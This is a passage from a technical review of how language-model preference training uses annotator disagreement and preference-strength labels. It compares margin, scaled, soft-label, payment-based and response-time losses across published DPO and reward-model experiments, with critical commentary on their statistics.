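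Showing annotators the same item twice is a more direct test. If everyone shares one preference and makes independent mistakes at a similar rate, people should contradict themselves about as often as they contradict each other. In a translation study by Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, students comparing translations agreed with their own earlier answers at 0.51 and with one another at 0.24. The gap suggests lasting differences between people, although the students' memory of their first answers could have widened it.

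Lasting differences can still be mistakes, since an annotator may misread the guidelines in the same way every time. A developer could look for the cause of a disagreement by giving annotators more information. If the disagreement disappears when they see a fact-check, it came from a factual error. If it disappears when the prompt states who is asking and why, annotators had been interpreting the task differently. Disagreement that remains after both changes, and persists when the same people judge again, is probably a difference in taste or values. Neither MultiPref nor HelpSteer2 was designed to make these comparisons.

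### Voting, averaging and keeping every label

Developers usually reduce several labels to one by majority vote. Ali and colleagues compared this with four alternatives, using DPO to train seven models on the toxicity ratings. An AI judge then scored the trained models' responses.

| Treatment of several ratings | Fall in toxicity, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 24.2 |
| Average them | 22.9 |
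| Majority vote | 15.8 |
| Use only the first person's rating | 14.6 |
| Keep only unanimous items | 3.9 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority vote did. Ali and colleagues take this as a sign that disagreement carries information about safety. The gain could also come from averaging, which cancels random errors and would help even if all disagreement were noise. Discarding contested items did badly here, but that may be partly because it left only the roughly 15% of items on which raters were unanimous.

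In the same study, toxicity fell more with finer scales, by 24.2 points with five levels, 22.5 with three and 19.8 with two. The researchers made the shorter scales by merging answers from the longest one, and removed neutral ratings from the two-level version, so it may have done worse partly because it had less data.

The choice of raters also affected toxicity, but less than the method of handling their disagreements. Models trained on women's ratings were 3.5 points less toxic than models trained on men's, while the difference between keeping every rating and taking a majority vote was 8.4 points.

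### Weighting annotators by reliability

Huang and colleagues' method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization, estimates how often each annotator reports A, B or a tie for each possible true preference. Because the true preferences are unknown, the method alternates between inferring them from the labels and the current estimates of these rates, and updating the estimates to fit the inferred preferences.

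Ignoring ties, suppose one annotator is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. The first picks A and the others pick B. If A and B were equally likely to be better beforehand, the odds in favour of A are

$$\frac{0.9}{0.1} \times \frac{0.4}{0.6} \times \frac{0.4}{0.6} = 4,$$

so A is better with a probability of 80%, although it lost the vote.

The method then removes pairs it considers ties and weights the DPO loss by how much reliable annotators agree. The weights vary only moderately. With the simplest setting and equally reliable annotators, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88 and a three-to-two split gets 0.51. The method does not use preference strength, because it first reduces every label to A, B or a tie.

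An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way on MultiPref won 46.6% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts scored by an AI judge, compared with 43.7% for ordinary DPO. Its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 35.6% to 38.3%. A Qwen model improved on AlpacaEval 2 but fell slightly on Arena-Hard, from 78.2% to 77.1%. Gains were much larger with SimPO, a variant of DPO that had trained badly on the HelpSteer2 data.

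It isn't clear that these gains come from finding reliable people. The share of MultiPref pairs treated as ties, and therefore removed, rose from 12% to 29%. Just removing the pairs in which annotators felt least confident raised the Llama model's Arena-Hard score to 45.2%, about half the method's improvement. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so the researchers treated everyone who gave the first label on a pair as one person, everyone who gave the second label as another, and so on. The method still helped, although each of these "annotators" may have been many people.

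A more fundamental problem is that the method measures annotators' reliability by their agreement with others. If a minority consistently prefers short answers, the method will rate them as unreliable and reduce their influence.

### Losses that allow for wrong labels

Random labeling errors shrink the reward gaps that a model learns. A noise-robust loss corrects for this by keeping all the labels but adding the expected mistakes to the model's prediction before comparing it with them. With an assumed error rate of 16%, an observed 80% preference for A gives a gap of 2.8 instead of 1.4. But if the other 20% really do prefer B, 1.4 was correct, and the loss has doubled the gap by treating their preferences as mistakes.

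Pan and colleagues' method drops suspicious labels. It matches labels with the model's predictions for texts of similar meaning, and a match gets a higher penalty the more the texts or the ratings differ. The labels with the highest penalties, up to the estimated share of noise, are left unmatched and don't affect training.

The researchers tested the method by converting ratings to binary labels and flipping 20% of them at random. On HelpSteer, squared error was 0.083 with ordinary training, 0.080 with a standard correction for label noise, and 0.063 with their method. Because the researchers introduced the errors, the experiment shows that the method can recover from mistakes, but not how it treats people who hold an unusual view, whose labels would also conflict with those on similar texts.

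### Predicting the spread of judgements

Zhang and colleagues train the reward model to predict disagreement. It gives each response an average reward and a variance, which represents how much people's opinions of the response differ. The difference in reward between two responses then follows a bell curve. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and more than 1.5 as a strong one. Training fits the probabilities of these outcomes to the labels from all annotators.

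Strength ratings are useful here because they distinguish a small difference between responses from one that divides annotators. In the example below, the chance that the difference favours A is 69% for both pairs.

| | Average difference | Standard deviation | Strongly prefer A | Tie | Strongly prefer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar responses | 0.5 | 1 | 16% | 34% | 2% |
| Divisive responses | 1.5 | 3 | 50% | 12% | 16% |

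Choice frequencies can't distinguish these pairs, but strength labels and ties can.

The model predicted individual annotators' choices about as well as a standard one, with 66% accuracy on MultiPref. It was better at telling a pair of responses that strongly divided annotators from a pair they agreed on, picking out the divided pair 61.5% of the time, compared with 45.8% for the standard model. An earlier version that did not use ties or strength scored 54.9%. On HelpSteer2 the two versions were almost equal, at 58.2% and 57.3%, so the benefit of strength labels is uncertain. A different model, which predicts how many people would give each score from 1 to 5, did best on that dataset, with 64.8%.

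Zhang and colleagues used this last model to search WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, for prompts likely to divide people. Of the 50 prompts it ranked highest, 21 raised the question of whether to comply or refuse, and another 8 were unclear. In all 21, the benchmark's AI judge had favoured the response that complied. A developer could use the same kind of model to find pairs that need more annotators or a clearer prompt. At 64.8%, though, it would rank a pair that divides annotators below one they agree on about a third of the time.

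## Training experiments with human strength ratings

The most direct test of strength ratings is to train two models on the same comparisons, one with the ratings and one without, and see which is better. Meta ran an early test of this kind for Llama 2, its 2023 family of language models. Annotators compared two responses and marked the preferred one "significantly better", "better", "slightly better", or "negligibly better or unsure". The researchers then trained reward models with no margin, with margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for those four labels, and with margins a third as large.

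According to Meta's *Llama 2* report, the margins raised accuracy on "significantly better" pairs from about 79% to about 81%, and accuracy across all pairs by about half a percentage point. Accuracy varied far more with the strength of the preference than with the loss. Meta's helpfulness reward model picked the preferred response in about 81% of "significantly better" pairs but only about 55% of near-ties, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

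Near-ties also became more common as the project went on, because annotators were comparing responses from better and better versions of the model. A near-tie has a margin of 0, which makes the margin loss equal to the plain loss, so the margin came to affect a smaller share of the comparisons.

Meta removed the margin from the loss for Llama 3 in 2024. Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* explains that the improvement from the margin shrank as the amount of data grew, but gives no figures. Annotators still rated strength on four levels, and Meta used these ratings to select data, training only on pairs with one of the top two labels.

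### The matched comparison in HelpSteer2-Preference

A fair comparison of losses must use the same prompts and responses for every method, and Wang and colleagues built a dataset for this in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Annotators rated two responses to each prompt for qualities such as helpfulness on a five-point scale from 0 to 4, then said which was better and how strongly they preferred it. After filtering, 6,766 pairs remained for training. Every reward model started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

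The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, which contains 2,985 response pairs. The overall score is the average of the four categories.

| Training | Chat | Harder chat | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 | 91.5 |
| Margin loss | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 | 91.5 |
| Scaled loss | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 | 93.0 |
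| Ratings, then plain loss | 98.9 | 82.9 | 93.7 | 95.4 | 92.7 |
| Ratings, then margin loss | 98.3 | 83.8 | 94.0 | 95.8 | 93.0 |
| Ratings, then scaled loss | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 | 93.7 |

The scaled loss beat the plain loss by 1.2 points when training started from the language model, and by 1.0 point when it started from a reward model already trained on ratings. The margin loss gained nothing in the first case and 0.3 points in the second.

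A gain of about one point is small for this test. If all 2,985 pairs counted equally, a score near 92% would have a standard error of about half a point. For each model, Wang and colleagues also ran RewardBench on the last checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) and the three with the lowest validation loss, then reported the highest score. This makes every score in the table somewhat too high and adds some chance variation to the differences. The scaled loss scored higher in both settings, which is evidence in its favour, although the two tests used the same comparisons.

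Training on ratings of single responses worked about as well as training on strength ratings (scores of 93.0 and 92.7). Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the feedback matters little as long as the loss uses all the information in it. Still, the two formats seem to carry partly different information. Using annotators' directly stated preferences for the second stage of training gave a score of 93.7, while using preferences inferred from the differences between ratings gave 92.9, no better than the ratings alone.

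The choice of data mattered about as much as the choice of loss. Restoring the tasks on which annotators disagreed widely lowered the best model's score from 93.7 to 92.7. Replacing the scaled loss with the plain one caused the same drop.

### From reward model to policy

The advantage nearly disappeared when Wang and colleagues trained policies. They adapted the three losses to DPO and used each to train the same 70-billion-parameter model on the same pairs. AI judges evaluated the resulting models on three benchmarks. MT-Bench scores 80 two-turn conversations out of 10, and the other two measure how often a model's responses beat those of a fixed baseline model.

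| Model | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.22 | 38.1 | 55.7 |
| Plain DPO | 8.66 | 40.4 | 52.8 |
| Margin DPO | 8.58 | 41.1 | 52.6 |
| Scaled DPO | 8.74 | 41.0 | 52.9 |

On Arena Hard, the scaled version beat the plain one by 0.1 points, but each score had a margin of error of nearly 3 points. The differences on AlpacaEval 2 were also smaller than the standard error of about 1.7 points. The scaled version's clearest lead was on MT-Bench, which the researchers also used to choose checkpoints. All three versions scored lower on Arena Hard than the model they started from, so DPO did not work especially well in this setting.

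How the researchers obtained the preference pairs affected scores more than the choice of loss function did. Plain DPO scored 47.7% on Arena Hard and 32.6% on AlpacaEval 2 when trained on pairs inferred from the ratings, about 5 and 8 points lower than when trained on directly stated preferences.

Wang and colleagues got much better results from reinforcement learning with their best reward model, which they had improved further by extrapolating its weights. The resulting policy scored 85.0% on Arena Hard. The researchers didn't train a policy with a reward model that used the plain loss, so this result shows that their reward model was useful but not that strength ratings were the reason. A one-point gain in reward-model accuracy could grow or vanish during reinforcement learning, and this experiment doesn't show which happens.

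### Three experiments with stated payments

Whitfill and Slocum tested willingness to pay, a more demanding kind of strength rating. Five labellers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, stated the amounts that form the CardinalPrefs dataset. The researchers compared ordinary DPO with a version that fits the implicit reward gap to the stated amount by squared error.

The first experiment was small enough for labellers to judge whole models. Each trial had two candidate models that differed on only three prompts. A labeller compared and priced the responses to each prompt, then said which model was better overall. Training adjusted only the weight given to one model in a mixture of the two. A method succeeded if it put more weight on the model the labeller preferred.

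The payment method succeeded in 90.3% of 401 trials and ordinary DPO in 83.3%. The two methods chose different models in only 48 trials, where the payment method succeeded 91.7% of the time and ordinary DPO 33.3%. These rates add up to more than 100% because both choices counted as correct when the labeller had no overall preference, which must have happened in 12 trials. In the other 36, the payment method was right 32 times and ordinary DPO 4 times.

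This result gives some idea of how often the impossibility theorem matters in practice. Binary comparisons led to the same choice as payments in 88% of trials, and payments were much more reliable in the other 12%. Payments also failed in 39 trials, so adding up the three amounts didn't always match a labeller's overall judgement.

There are two reasons to expect a smaller advantage elsewhere. First, the labellers who priced the improvements also judged the models, and someone who has just given one improvement a high price may feel bound to prefer the model that has it. Second, Whitfill and Slocum piloted several labelling designs and expanded the one with promising results, which tends to favour designs that did well by chance in the pilot.

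In the second experiment, a reward model instead of people scored pairs of responses from UltraFeedback, a large public dataset. Ordinary DPO used only which response scored higher, while the other version used the exact difference in scores. Both trained a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters. Under the same reward model, training on exact differences raised the average reward over the starting model by 50% more than ordinary DPO did. After 2,000 steps, its average reward was already higher than ordinary DPO's after more than 14,000.

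Whitfill and Slocum infer that cardinal data would be worth collecting even if a developer could collect only a tenth as much of it. The comparison of steps supports a figure closer to a seventh, and only for labels without errors. The reward model used to score the policies also produced the labels, and its labels were perfectly consistent, whereas people's payments are noisy.

The third experiment used the human payments to train the same kind of model. The first five rows of the table show how often each policy's implicit reward ranked a held-out pair the same way the labeller did.

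| Test | Ordinary DPO (%) | Trained on payments (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, equal weight | 51.1 | 51.6 |
| Weighted by the stated payment | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| Weighted by importance, as judged by an AI model | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8 | 47.2 |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7 | 55.6 |
| Arena-Hard win rate | 3.8 | 5.9 |

Consistent with the theory, training on payments barely changed how many pairs the model ranked correctly, but it ranked more of the important pairs correctly and fewer of the stylistic ones. The AI model's judgments of importance are useful here because they weren't based on the payments.

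The absolute scores are very low, however. Overall, both models scored close to the 50% expected from random guessing, and they scored below it on differences of substance, so neither had learned much about what the labellers preferred. On Arena-Hard, the rise from 3.8% to 5.9% is 55% more wins, but on 500 prompts that means about 30 wins instead of 19. The 2.1-point difference has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so chance could explain it.

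The results also depended heavily on $\beta$, the constant that controls how far the policy moves from the starting model. Whitfill and Slocum used 0.1 for the main results. At 0.01, the model trained on payments ranked 65% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for ordinary DPO. At 0.25, both fell to 34%, well below chance. Ordinary DPO never did better than the model trained on payments, but swings this large suggest either unstable training or a small test set.

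The second and third experiments have a further problem, because the two methods they compare differ in their loss as well as their data. Ordinary DPO keeps widening the gap between the two responses in every pair, while squared error stops at a target, which could reduce overfitting even if the targets carried no information about strength. A squared-error method that gives every pair the same target, such as IPO, would have been a better baseline. If training on the payments still gave better results, the advantage would have to come from the amounts.

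### Can labellers' payments be trusted?

Five people labelled the CardinalPrefs training data, but each item has an amount from only one of them, so a researcher can't tell whether an unusually high amount reflects the prompt or the person. On a small separate set that several people judged, they agreed about 67% of the time. Labellers also earned bonuses for agreeing with each other, which may have encouraged them to guess what others would say.

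Labellers did not actually pay the amounts they named, and people often overstate what they would pay when the question is hypothetical, although Whitfill and Slocum cite economic research in which stated and real payments were broadly similar. Exaggeration causes problems only if people exaggerate more on some prompts than on others, because doubling every amount leaves the best model unchanged. For example, a labeller might name a large sum for medical accuracy because that seems the responsible answer, but name what they would really pay for better spelling. The researchers also tried asking labellers to value each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1, instead of in money.

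Whitfill and Slocum offer two further pieces of evidence that the amounts contain information missing from binary choices. One is that the amounts, pooled across labellers, don't follow the logistic curve in the Bradley–Terry model. But that curve describes the errors people make when they choose. The model allows the true differences between responses to have any distribution, so the shape of the pooled amounts is not evidence against it.

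The other is the 56% smaller squared error on held-out amounts, where the payment model had the advantage of information about the scale. That advantage alone can determine which model has the smaller error. Suppose the amounts for three pairs are 1, 2 and 3, and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6. The predictions are exactly proportional to the amounts, but their average squared error is 4.7. A model that predicts 2 for every pair, and so doesn't distinguish large improvements from small ones, has an error of 0.7. Whitfill and Slocum rescaled the amounts to have the spread that the Bradley–Terry model implies, but this helps only if the gaps that DPO learned also have that spread. A fairer test would first multiply DPO's gaps by the constant that best fits the amounts, or would compare correlations.

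### Later tests of the scaled and margin losses

By 2025, many developers treated the choice of loss as settled. Wang and colleagues cited the earlier result when they trained the reward models for *HelpSteer3-Preference* with the scaled loss, and they did not retest the plain or margin losses. The new dataset has 40,476 pairs, more than four times as many as its predecessor, and covers science, programming and 13 languages besides English.

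They also stopped using RewardBench, the benchmark behind that earlier result, because the best models had passed 95% and some correct answers could be identified by their formatting. In mathematics, for example, only the correct responses put the final answer in a box. They replaced it with RM-Bench, which pairs good answers with copies that contain small deliberate errors, and JudgeBench, which tests whether a model can recognise correct answers to hard questions. Models trained on HelpSteer3 scored 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, compared with 70.1% and 64.3% for the best earlier reward models.

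Accuracy on these benchmarks poorly predicted the policy's performance. The researchers used three of the reward models for reinforcement learning on a model that initially scored 62.4% on Arena Hard.

| Reward model | RM-Bench (%) | JudgeBench (%) | Policy on Arena Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the multilingual pairs | 82.4 | 69.4 | 69.8 |
| Trained on the English pairs | 79.9 | 73.7 | 87.0 |
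| From HelpSteer2-Preference | 70.7 | 66.9 | 80.7 |

The reward model with the best RM-Bench score produced the weakest policy. Length may explain part of this. The multilingual reward model was much less likely to score a long wrong answer above a short correct one, which raises its RM-Bench score, but the AI judges that evaluate policies tend to favor long answers. Since a 12-point difference on RM-Bench did not predict which policy would be better, the scaled loss's one-point gain on RewardBench is weak evidence of policy quality.

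That gain was also not consistent in smaller models. Afsharrad and colleagues tested models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the scaled loss beat the margin loss in 7 of the 12 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark and lost in 5. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on HelpSteer2, the dataset where the scaled loss had won by 1.2 points, scored 80.2% on RewardBench with the margin loss and 75.7% with the scaled loss.

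Their benchmark tables leave out the plain loss, so the tables can't show whether using strength in either way was better than ignoring it. Their results also suggest that scores from single runs can vary by a few points. When the researchers shifted growing shares of the strength labels by one step, their own model's RewardBench score ranged from 80.8% to 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for unaltered labels. Differences of a few points between losses therefore need repeated runs to confirm them.

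A September 2026 test of DPO does include the plain loss. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) trained Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on the human ratings in HelpSteer3. A reward model compared each policy's answers with those of ordinary DPO on 800 prompts. A win rate of 50% means no difference, and the margin of error is about 3.4 percentage points.

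| Method | Uses strength | Wins against DPO, 1B (%) | Wins against DPO, 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margins of 1, 2 and 3 | Yes | 50.6 | 54.8 |
| Margins of 0.75, 1.5 and 2.25 | Yes | 51.4 | 52.8 |
| Soft labels | Yes | 49.1 | 45.8 |
| SimPO | No | 51.2 | 58.9 |
| Margins, length correction and learned prompt scale | Yes | 61.5 | 65.3 |

Adding margins to DPO made no detectable difference for the small model. The larger model won slightly more often than chance with margins of 1, 2 and 3, but its average reward was not clearly higher than ordinary DPO's. SimPO, which does not use strength ratings and divides each response's log-probability by its length, beat all the simple strength-based methods on the larger model.

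The settings help explain the weak effect of the margins. Khorasani and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.05, so training would have to multiply the odds of the preferred response by $e^{20}$, about 500 million, to reach even the smallest margin. The gaps therefore stay far below the margins for much of training. At a gap of zero, the push from the margin loss is 0.73 for "slightly better", 0.88 for "better" and 0.95 for "much better", so the strongest label counts only 1.3 times as much as the weakest, compared with 3 times under the scaled loss. Margins used this way mostly make every update larger and use little of the information in the ratings.

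The best method keeps the margins, corrects for length, and adds a scale $q$ that depends on the prompt:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\Delta - m}{q(x)}\right).$$

A large $q$ makes the loss less sensitive to whether the gap reaches the margin on that prompt. To estimate $q$, Khorasani and colleagues trained five extra models, each on four fifths of the prompts, and measured how far their gaps fell from the margins on the remaining fifth. They then fitted a small network that predicts a scale between 0.5 and 2 from the prompt. The aim resembles correcting for annotators who are noisier on some prompts than on others, but they don't claim that $q$ measures that noise, and it could equally reflect the extra models' mistakes.

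With $q$ fixed at 1 and everything else the same, the larger model's win rate fell from 65.3% to 56.6%. The learned scale therefore accounts for most of the improvement over DPO. This comparison doesn't isolate the value of the strength ratings, because both versions used them as margins.

Each result comes from one training run, and the margin of error accounts only for the choice of test prompts. The soft-label result suggests that variation between runs also matters. At the chosen setting, the soft labels had targets of 90% or more, so their loss was close to ordinary DPO's early in training. Yet the larger model trained with soft labels lost to the one trained with ordinary DPO by more than the margin of error.

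Khorasani and colleagues also checked whether strength labels predict agreement. They took pairs on which all but one of the annotators preferred the same response, and looked at the remaining annotator's choice. That person agreed 96.4% of the time when the others' preferences were weak and 100% when they were stronger. The way the dataset was filtered guarantees the 100% figure, so it isn't evidence that the labels predict agreement. The three annotations left for each pair never span more than two points, so if two annotators both answer 2, the third can't have answered −1. Only pairs with two answers of 1 can include a dissenting third answer. Testing the claim would require the unfiltered annotations.

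### What strength costs to collect

The five labellers for CardinalPrefs estimated that naming an amount of money made each comparison take roughly 6–10% longer, but their times weren't measured. Choosing between "slightly better" and "much better" is probably quicker than deciding on an amount.

If pay depends on time, a binary comparison that costs a dollar would cost $1.06 to $1.10 with a strength rating. A budget for 10,000 binary comparisons would then pay for about 9,100 to 9,400 comparisons with strength ratings. The ratings are worth collecting if they add more than the 600 to 900 lost comparisons would have.

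Those pairs may add little to performance. Wang and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter model on HelpSteer2-Preference and on all of HelpSteer3, which provided about five times as many pairs after ties were removed. The score rose from 77.3% to 78.5% on RM-Bench and from 68.6% to 68.9% on JudgeBench. The prompts also differed, and the English pairs alone did better than the full set, so the figures don't isolate the effect of extra data. They suggest that losing 6–9% of the pairs would do little harm, and that even a small benefit from strength ratings could make up for the loss.

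## Training experiments with simulated or inferred strength

When human ratings of preference strength fail to improve a model, the ratings may be too noisy, or strength may matter little for training. Researchers can test which explanation is right by taking strength from an AI judge's scores, a known reward function or a by-product of annotation, such as the time a person took to choose. These experiments can show whether accurate strength would help, but not whether people can supply it. People may not be able to do so reliably. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people repeat their judgements after three days and found "slightly better" labels too inconsistent to use for testing models.

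### Soft labels from AI ratings and votes

Kim and colleagues tested their soft-label method, Margin Matching Preference Optimization, with two sources of preference strength. For UltraFeedback, they used the difference between GPT-4's ratings of two responses, each on a scale from 1 to 10. SHP, a dataset of answers to Reddit posts, has no ratings, so they used the difference in net votes. The table gives MT-Bench scores out of 10.

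| Model | Source of strength | Before | Ordinary DPO | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2B | GPT-4 ratings | 4.73 | 6.09 | 6.10 |
| Gemma, 2B | Reddit votes | 4.73 | 5.13 | 5.57 |
| Gemma, 7B | GPT-4 ratings | 6.84 | 7.40 | 7.53 |
| Gemma, 7B | Reddit votes | 6.84 | 6.49 | 7.23 |
| Llama 3, 8B | GPT-4 ratings | – | 7.41 | 7.58 |

Soft labels helped most on the vote data, where ordinary DPO left the larger Gemma model worse than before training. Votes are a noisy measure of quality, and a soft label lets the model treat a narrow lead as close to a tie. Vote counts are also hard to compare across forums, since an answer in a busy forum can collect more votes than an equally good one in a quiet forum.

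Softer targets can reduce overfitting even if they carry no information about strength. To check for this, the researchers lowered every target by the same amount, and the 7B model scored 7.12, below ordinary DPO. This suggests that the differences between targets matter. But the 0.13 points that soft labels added are probably less than the variation in scores between runs. Removing the 6% of UltraFeedback pairs with equal ratings lowered ordinary DPO's score from 7.40 to 6.93, even though a model should learn little from those pairs.

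The reward models give somewhat better evidence. The researchers sampled up to 256 responses to each MT-Bench question and had a reward model pick the best. Responses chosen by reward models trained on soft labels kept improving as the number of samples grew, while the quality of those chosen by ordinary reward models peaked at 64 samples. This peak suggests that larger samples had begun to expose errors in the ordinary models' scores. On RewardBench, soft labels raised the 7B reward model's accuracy from 73.3% to 74.6%.

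### Asking which of two preferences is stronger

A person may struggle to give numbers as consistent as an AI judge's. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* proposes an easier question. A labeller sees two preferences, say A over B and C over D, and says which is stronger. The policy's current gap for the weaker preference then becomes the margin for the stronger one:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\Delta_{\text{strong}} - \text{clip}(\Delta_{\text{weak}},\,0,\,10)\big)$$

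The method, called DPO-PoP, clips the margin to between 0 and 10 and uses a slowly updated copy of the policy to compute the gap for the weaker preference. Training treats that gap as a constant, because otherwise the policy could lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference.

Suppose the implicit reward gaps are 0.5 for the stronger preference and 0.4 for the weaker one. The push on the stronger gap is 0.48, compared with 0.38 under plain DPO. The margin is on the same scale as the policy's gaps, so it doesn't start far above them, as a fixed margin of 1 does. At the start of training every gap is zero, so the loss is the same as plain DPO's.

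Each comparison trains only the stronger preference, so the choice of comparisons acts as a weighting. The researchers used twice as many comparisons as preferences. If they drew both preferences at random, each preference appeared in about four comparisons. The strongest would be trained in nearly all of theirs, a middling one in about two, and the weakest in almost none. Random sampling therefore resembles the scaled loss, with weights that depend on rank. Even sampling instead trained each preference in two comparisons.

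In the main experiment, the researchers used AI judges' scores in UltraFeedback to determine which preference was stronger, then discarded the scores. The table gives averages over six runs with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. "True margin" means the difference between the judges' scores. The researchers used UltraRM, a reward model released with UltraFeedback, to determine wins against plain DPO.

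| Method | Accuracy on new pairs (%) | RewardBench (%) | Wins against plain DPO (%) | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 71.2 | 75.5 | – | 11.7 |
| Fixed margin of 1 | 71.2 | 75.8 | 54.9 | 11.7 |
| True margin | 71.9 | 77.5 | 61.3 | 12.4 |
| Loss scaled by true margin | 72.1 | 77.1 | 53.7 | 11.0 |
| DPO-PoP, even sampling | 80.0 | 76.7 | 57.8 | 12.3 |
| DPO-PoP, random sampling | 71.1 | 78.9 | 62.4 | 14.2 |

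Random sampling produced the text that won most often, although its lead over true margins was within the margin of error. An 8-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern.

Even sampling was far better at classifying new pairs but worse at generating text. It ranked more of the weak preferences correctly and fewer of the strong ones. Accuracy counts every pair equally, so a policy can raise it by getting many trivial pairs right at the cost of a few important ones. The researchers support this explanation with a bound on test error for linear reward models. One term in the bound grows with

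$$\sqrt{\sum_i \frac{1}{m_i^2}},$$

where $m_i$ is the margin for pair $i$. A single pair with a margin of 0.1 adds as much to the sum as 100 pairs with margins of 1, so training on many weak preferences loosens the guarantee. A looser guarantee doesn't prove worse performance, and DPO-PoP's margins change during training, which the bound doesn't cover.

The researchers also flipped up to half of the strength labels at random. Flipping half of them removes all information about which preference is stronger. Accuracy under even sampling still rose slightly as they added noise, so strength information can't explain why that accuracy was high. Win rates fell with noise under both kinds of sampling, which suggests that the information did help the policies write better responses.

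DPO-PoP also had an advantage in the main comparison that was unrelated to strength. It used two comparisons per preference, so its policies trained on twice as many examples as the others. A smaller experiment with 7,500 preferences shows how much the extra examples could matter.

| Method | Comparisons per preference | Wins against plain DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed margin of 1 | – | 56 |
| True margin | – | 60 |
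| DPO-PoP, random sampling | 1 | 57 |
| DPO-PoP, random sampling | 2 | 71 |
| DPO-PoP, random sampling | 4 | 77 |

With an equal number of training examples, DPO-PoP won less often than the method using true margins. It won more often only with more training, which the other methods didn't get. But even without the extra examples, using one comparison per preference, its accuracy on new pairs was 67%, compared with 64% to 65% for the other methods.

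The researchers then replaced the scores with an AI labeller, GPT-4.1-mini, which compared pairs drawn from 5,000 preferences. The resulting DPO-PoP policy won 65% of comparisons with plain DPO, while the policy trained with true margins won 58%. The DPO-PoP policy matched plain DPO's accuracy of 63% but had a slightly lower RewardBench score. Here too, it trained on twice as many examples.

The labeller's instructions defined a stronger preference as one where the chosen response is clearly better. In their example, choosing a dog poem over a cat poem counts as a strong preference when the request is for a poem about dogs. As with ordinary strength ratings, a labeller following this rule could give the same rating to correcting a misspelling as to correcting a dose.

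People did not provide these labels in either experiment. The researchers expect people to find the task easier than scoring, and cite Kiritchenko and Mohammad's work on best–worst scaling. Workers in that study compared words and short phrases, whereas a DPO-PoP label requires reading two prompts and four responses.

### Ranking preferences by time or agreement

Kaufmann and colleagues look for strength in data that annotation can produce without a further question, such as response time. People tend to choose faster when their preference is stronger, but some people are faster than others at everything. ResponseRank, their method, therefore uses only the order of the times within groups of similar comparisons:

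1. Group the comparisons by annotator, or by another factor that affects the signal.
2. Within each group, rank the preferences from strongest to weakest, for example from the fastest choice to the slowest.
3. Add a dummy entry with a gap of zero at the end of each ranking.
4. Train the reward model to make these rankings as probable as possible.

For a group of two preferences with reward gaps $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$, where the first was faster, the probability of the ranking is

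$$P = \frac{e^{\Delta_1}}{e^{\Delta_1}+e^{\Delta_2}+1} \times \frac{e^{\Delta_2}}{e^{\Delta_2}+1}.$$

Each fraction is the chance that the correct entry comes next, and the 1 belongs to the dummy entry. The loss is 0.72 if the gaps are 2 and 1, but 1.53 if they are 1 and 2, because the reward model then has the strengths in the wrong order. The plain loss would be 0.44 in both cases. A group with one preference gives exactly the Bradley–Terry loss, so a developer can mix in comparisons that have no strength signal.

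In synthetic tests, ResponseRank needed 61–83% as much data as a Bradley–Terry model to reach the same accuracy. Each run had only 50 training comparisons, so ResponseRank saved roughly 8 to 20. Each test simulated five annotators who worked at different speeds and was repeated 100 times. With all 50 comparisons and noiseless choices and response times, ResponseRank predicted 82.1% of new choices correctly and the Bradley–Terry model 77.7%. When a psychological model generated noisier response times, the scores were 77.7% and 76.3%.

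Controls confirmed that the benefit came from the response times. In the noiseless test, ResponseRank's accuracy fell to 69.0% when the times were shuffled and to 73.3% when all annotators' times were ranked together, both below the plain loss. A regression that converted times directly into gaps reached only 64.2%. When all the simulated annotators worked at the same speed, that regression was slightly better than ResponseRank, but it used the exact formula that had generated the times.

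The researchers then trained 8-billion-parameter Llama reward models on MultiPref, which contains real people's preferences. They labeled each pair with the preference of one randomly chosen annotator. The table gives averages over 30 runs. RewardBench 2 is a harder successor to RewardBench.

| Source of the ranking | RewardBench 2 (%) | RewardBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain loss) | 52.6 | 78.4 |
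| Random order | 47.7 | 76.3 |
| Response time | 47.2 | 74.0 |
| Annotator's stated strength | 53.2 | 79.2 |
| Agreement among four annotators | 55.6 | 80.0 |

Response time did no better than a random order. The recorded times included more than the choice, since annotators also rated separate qualities and justified their answers. Time rose with text length, with a typical per-annotator correlation of 0.47, but its correlation with agreement was only −0.08.

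The annotators' own strength labels, "slight" or "clear", added 0.6 points on RewardBench 2, a difference that could easily be chance. The labels did carry some information, because a random order lowered the score by almost five points. But two levels give few rankings, and a third of the comparisons had no partner with a different label, so they were trained with the plain loss.

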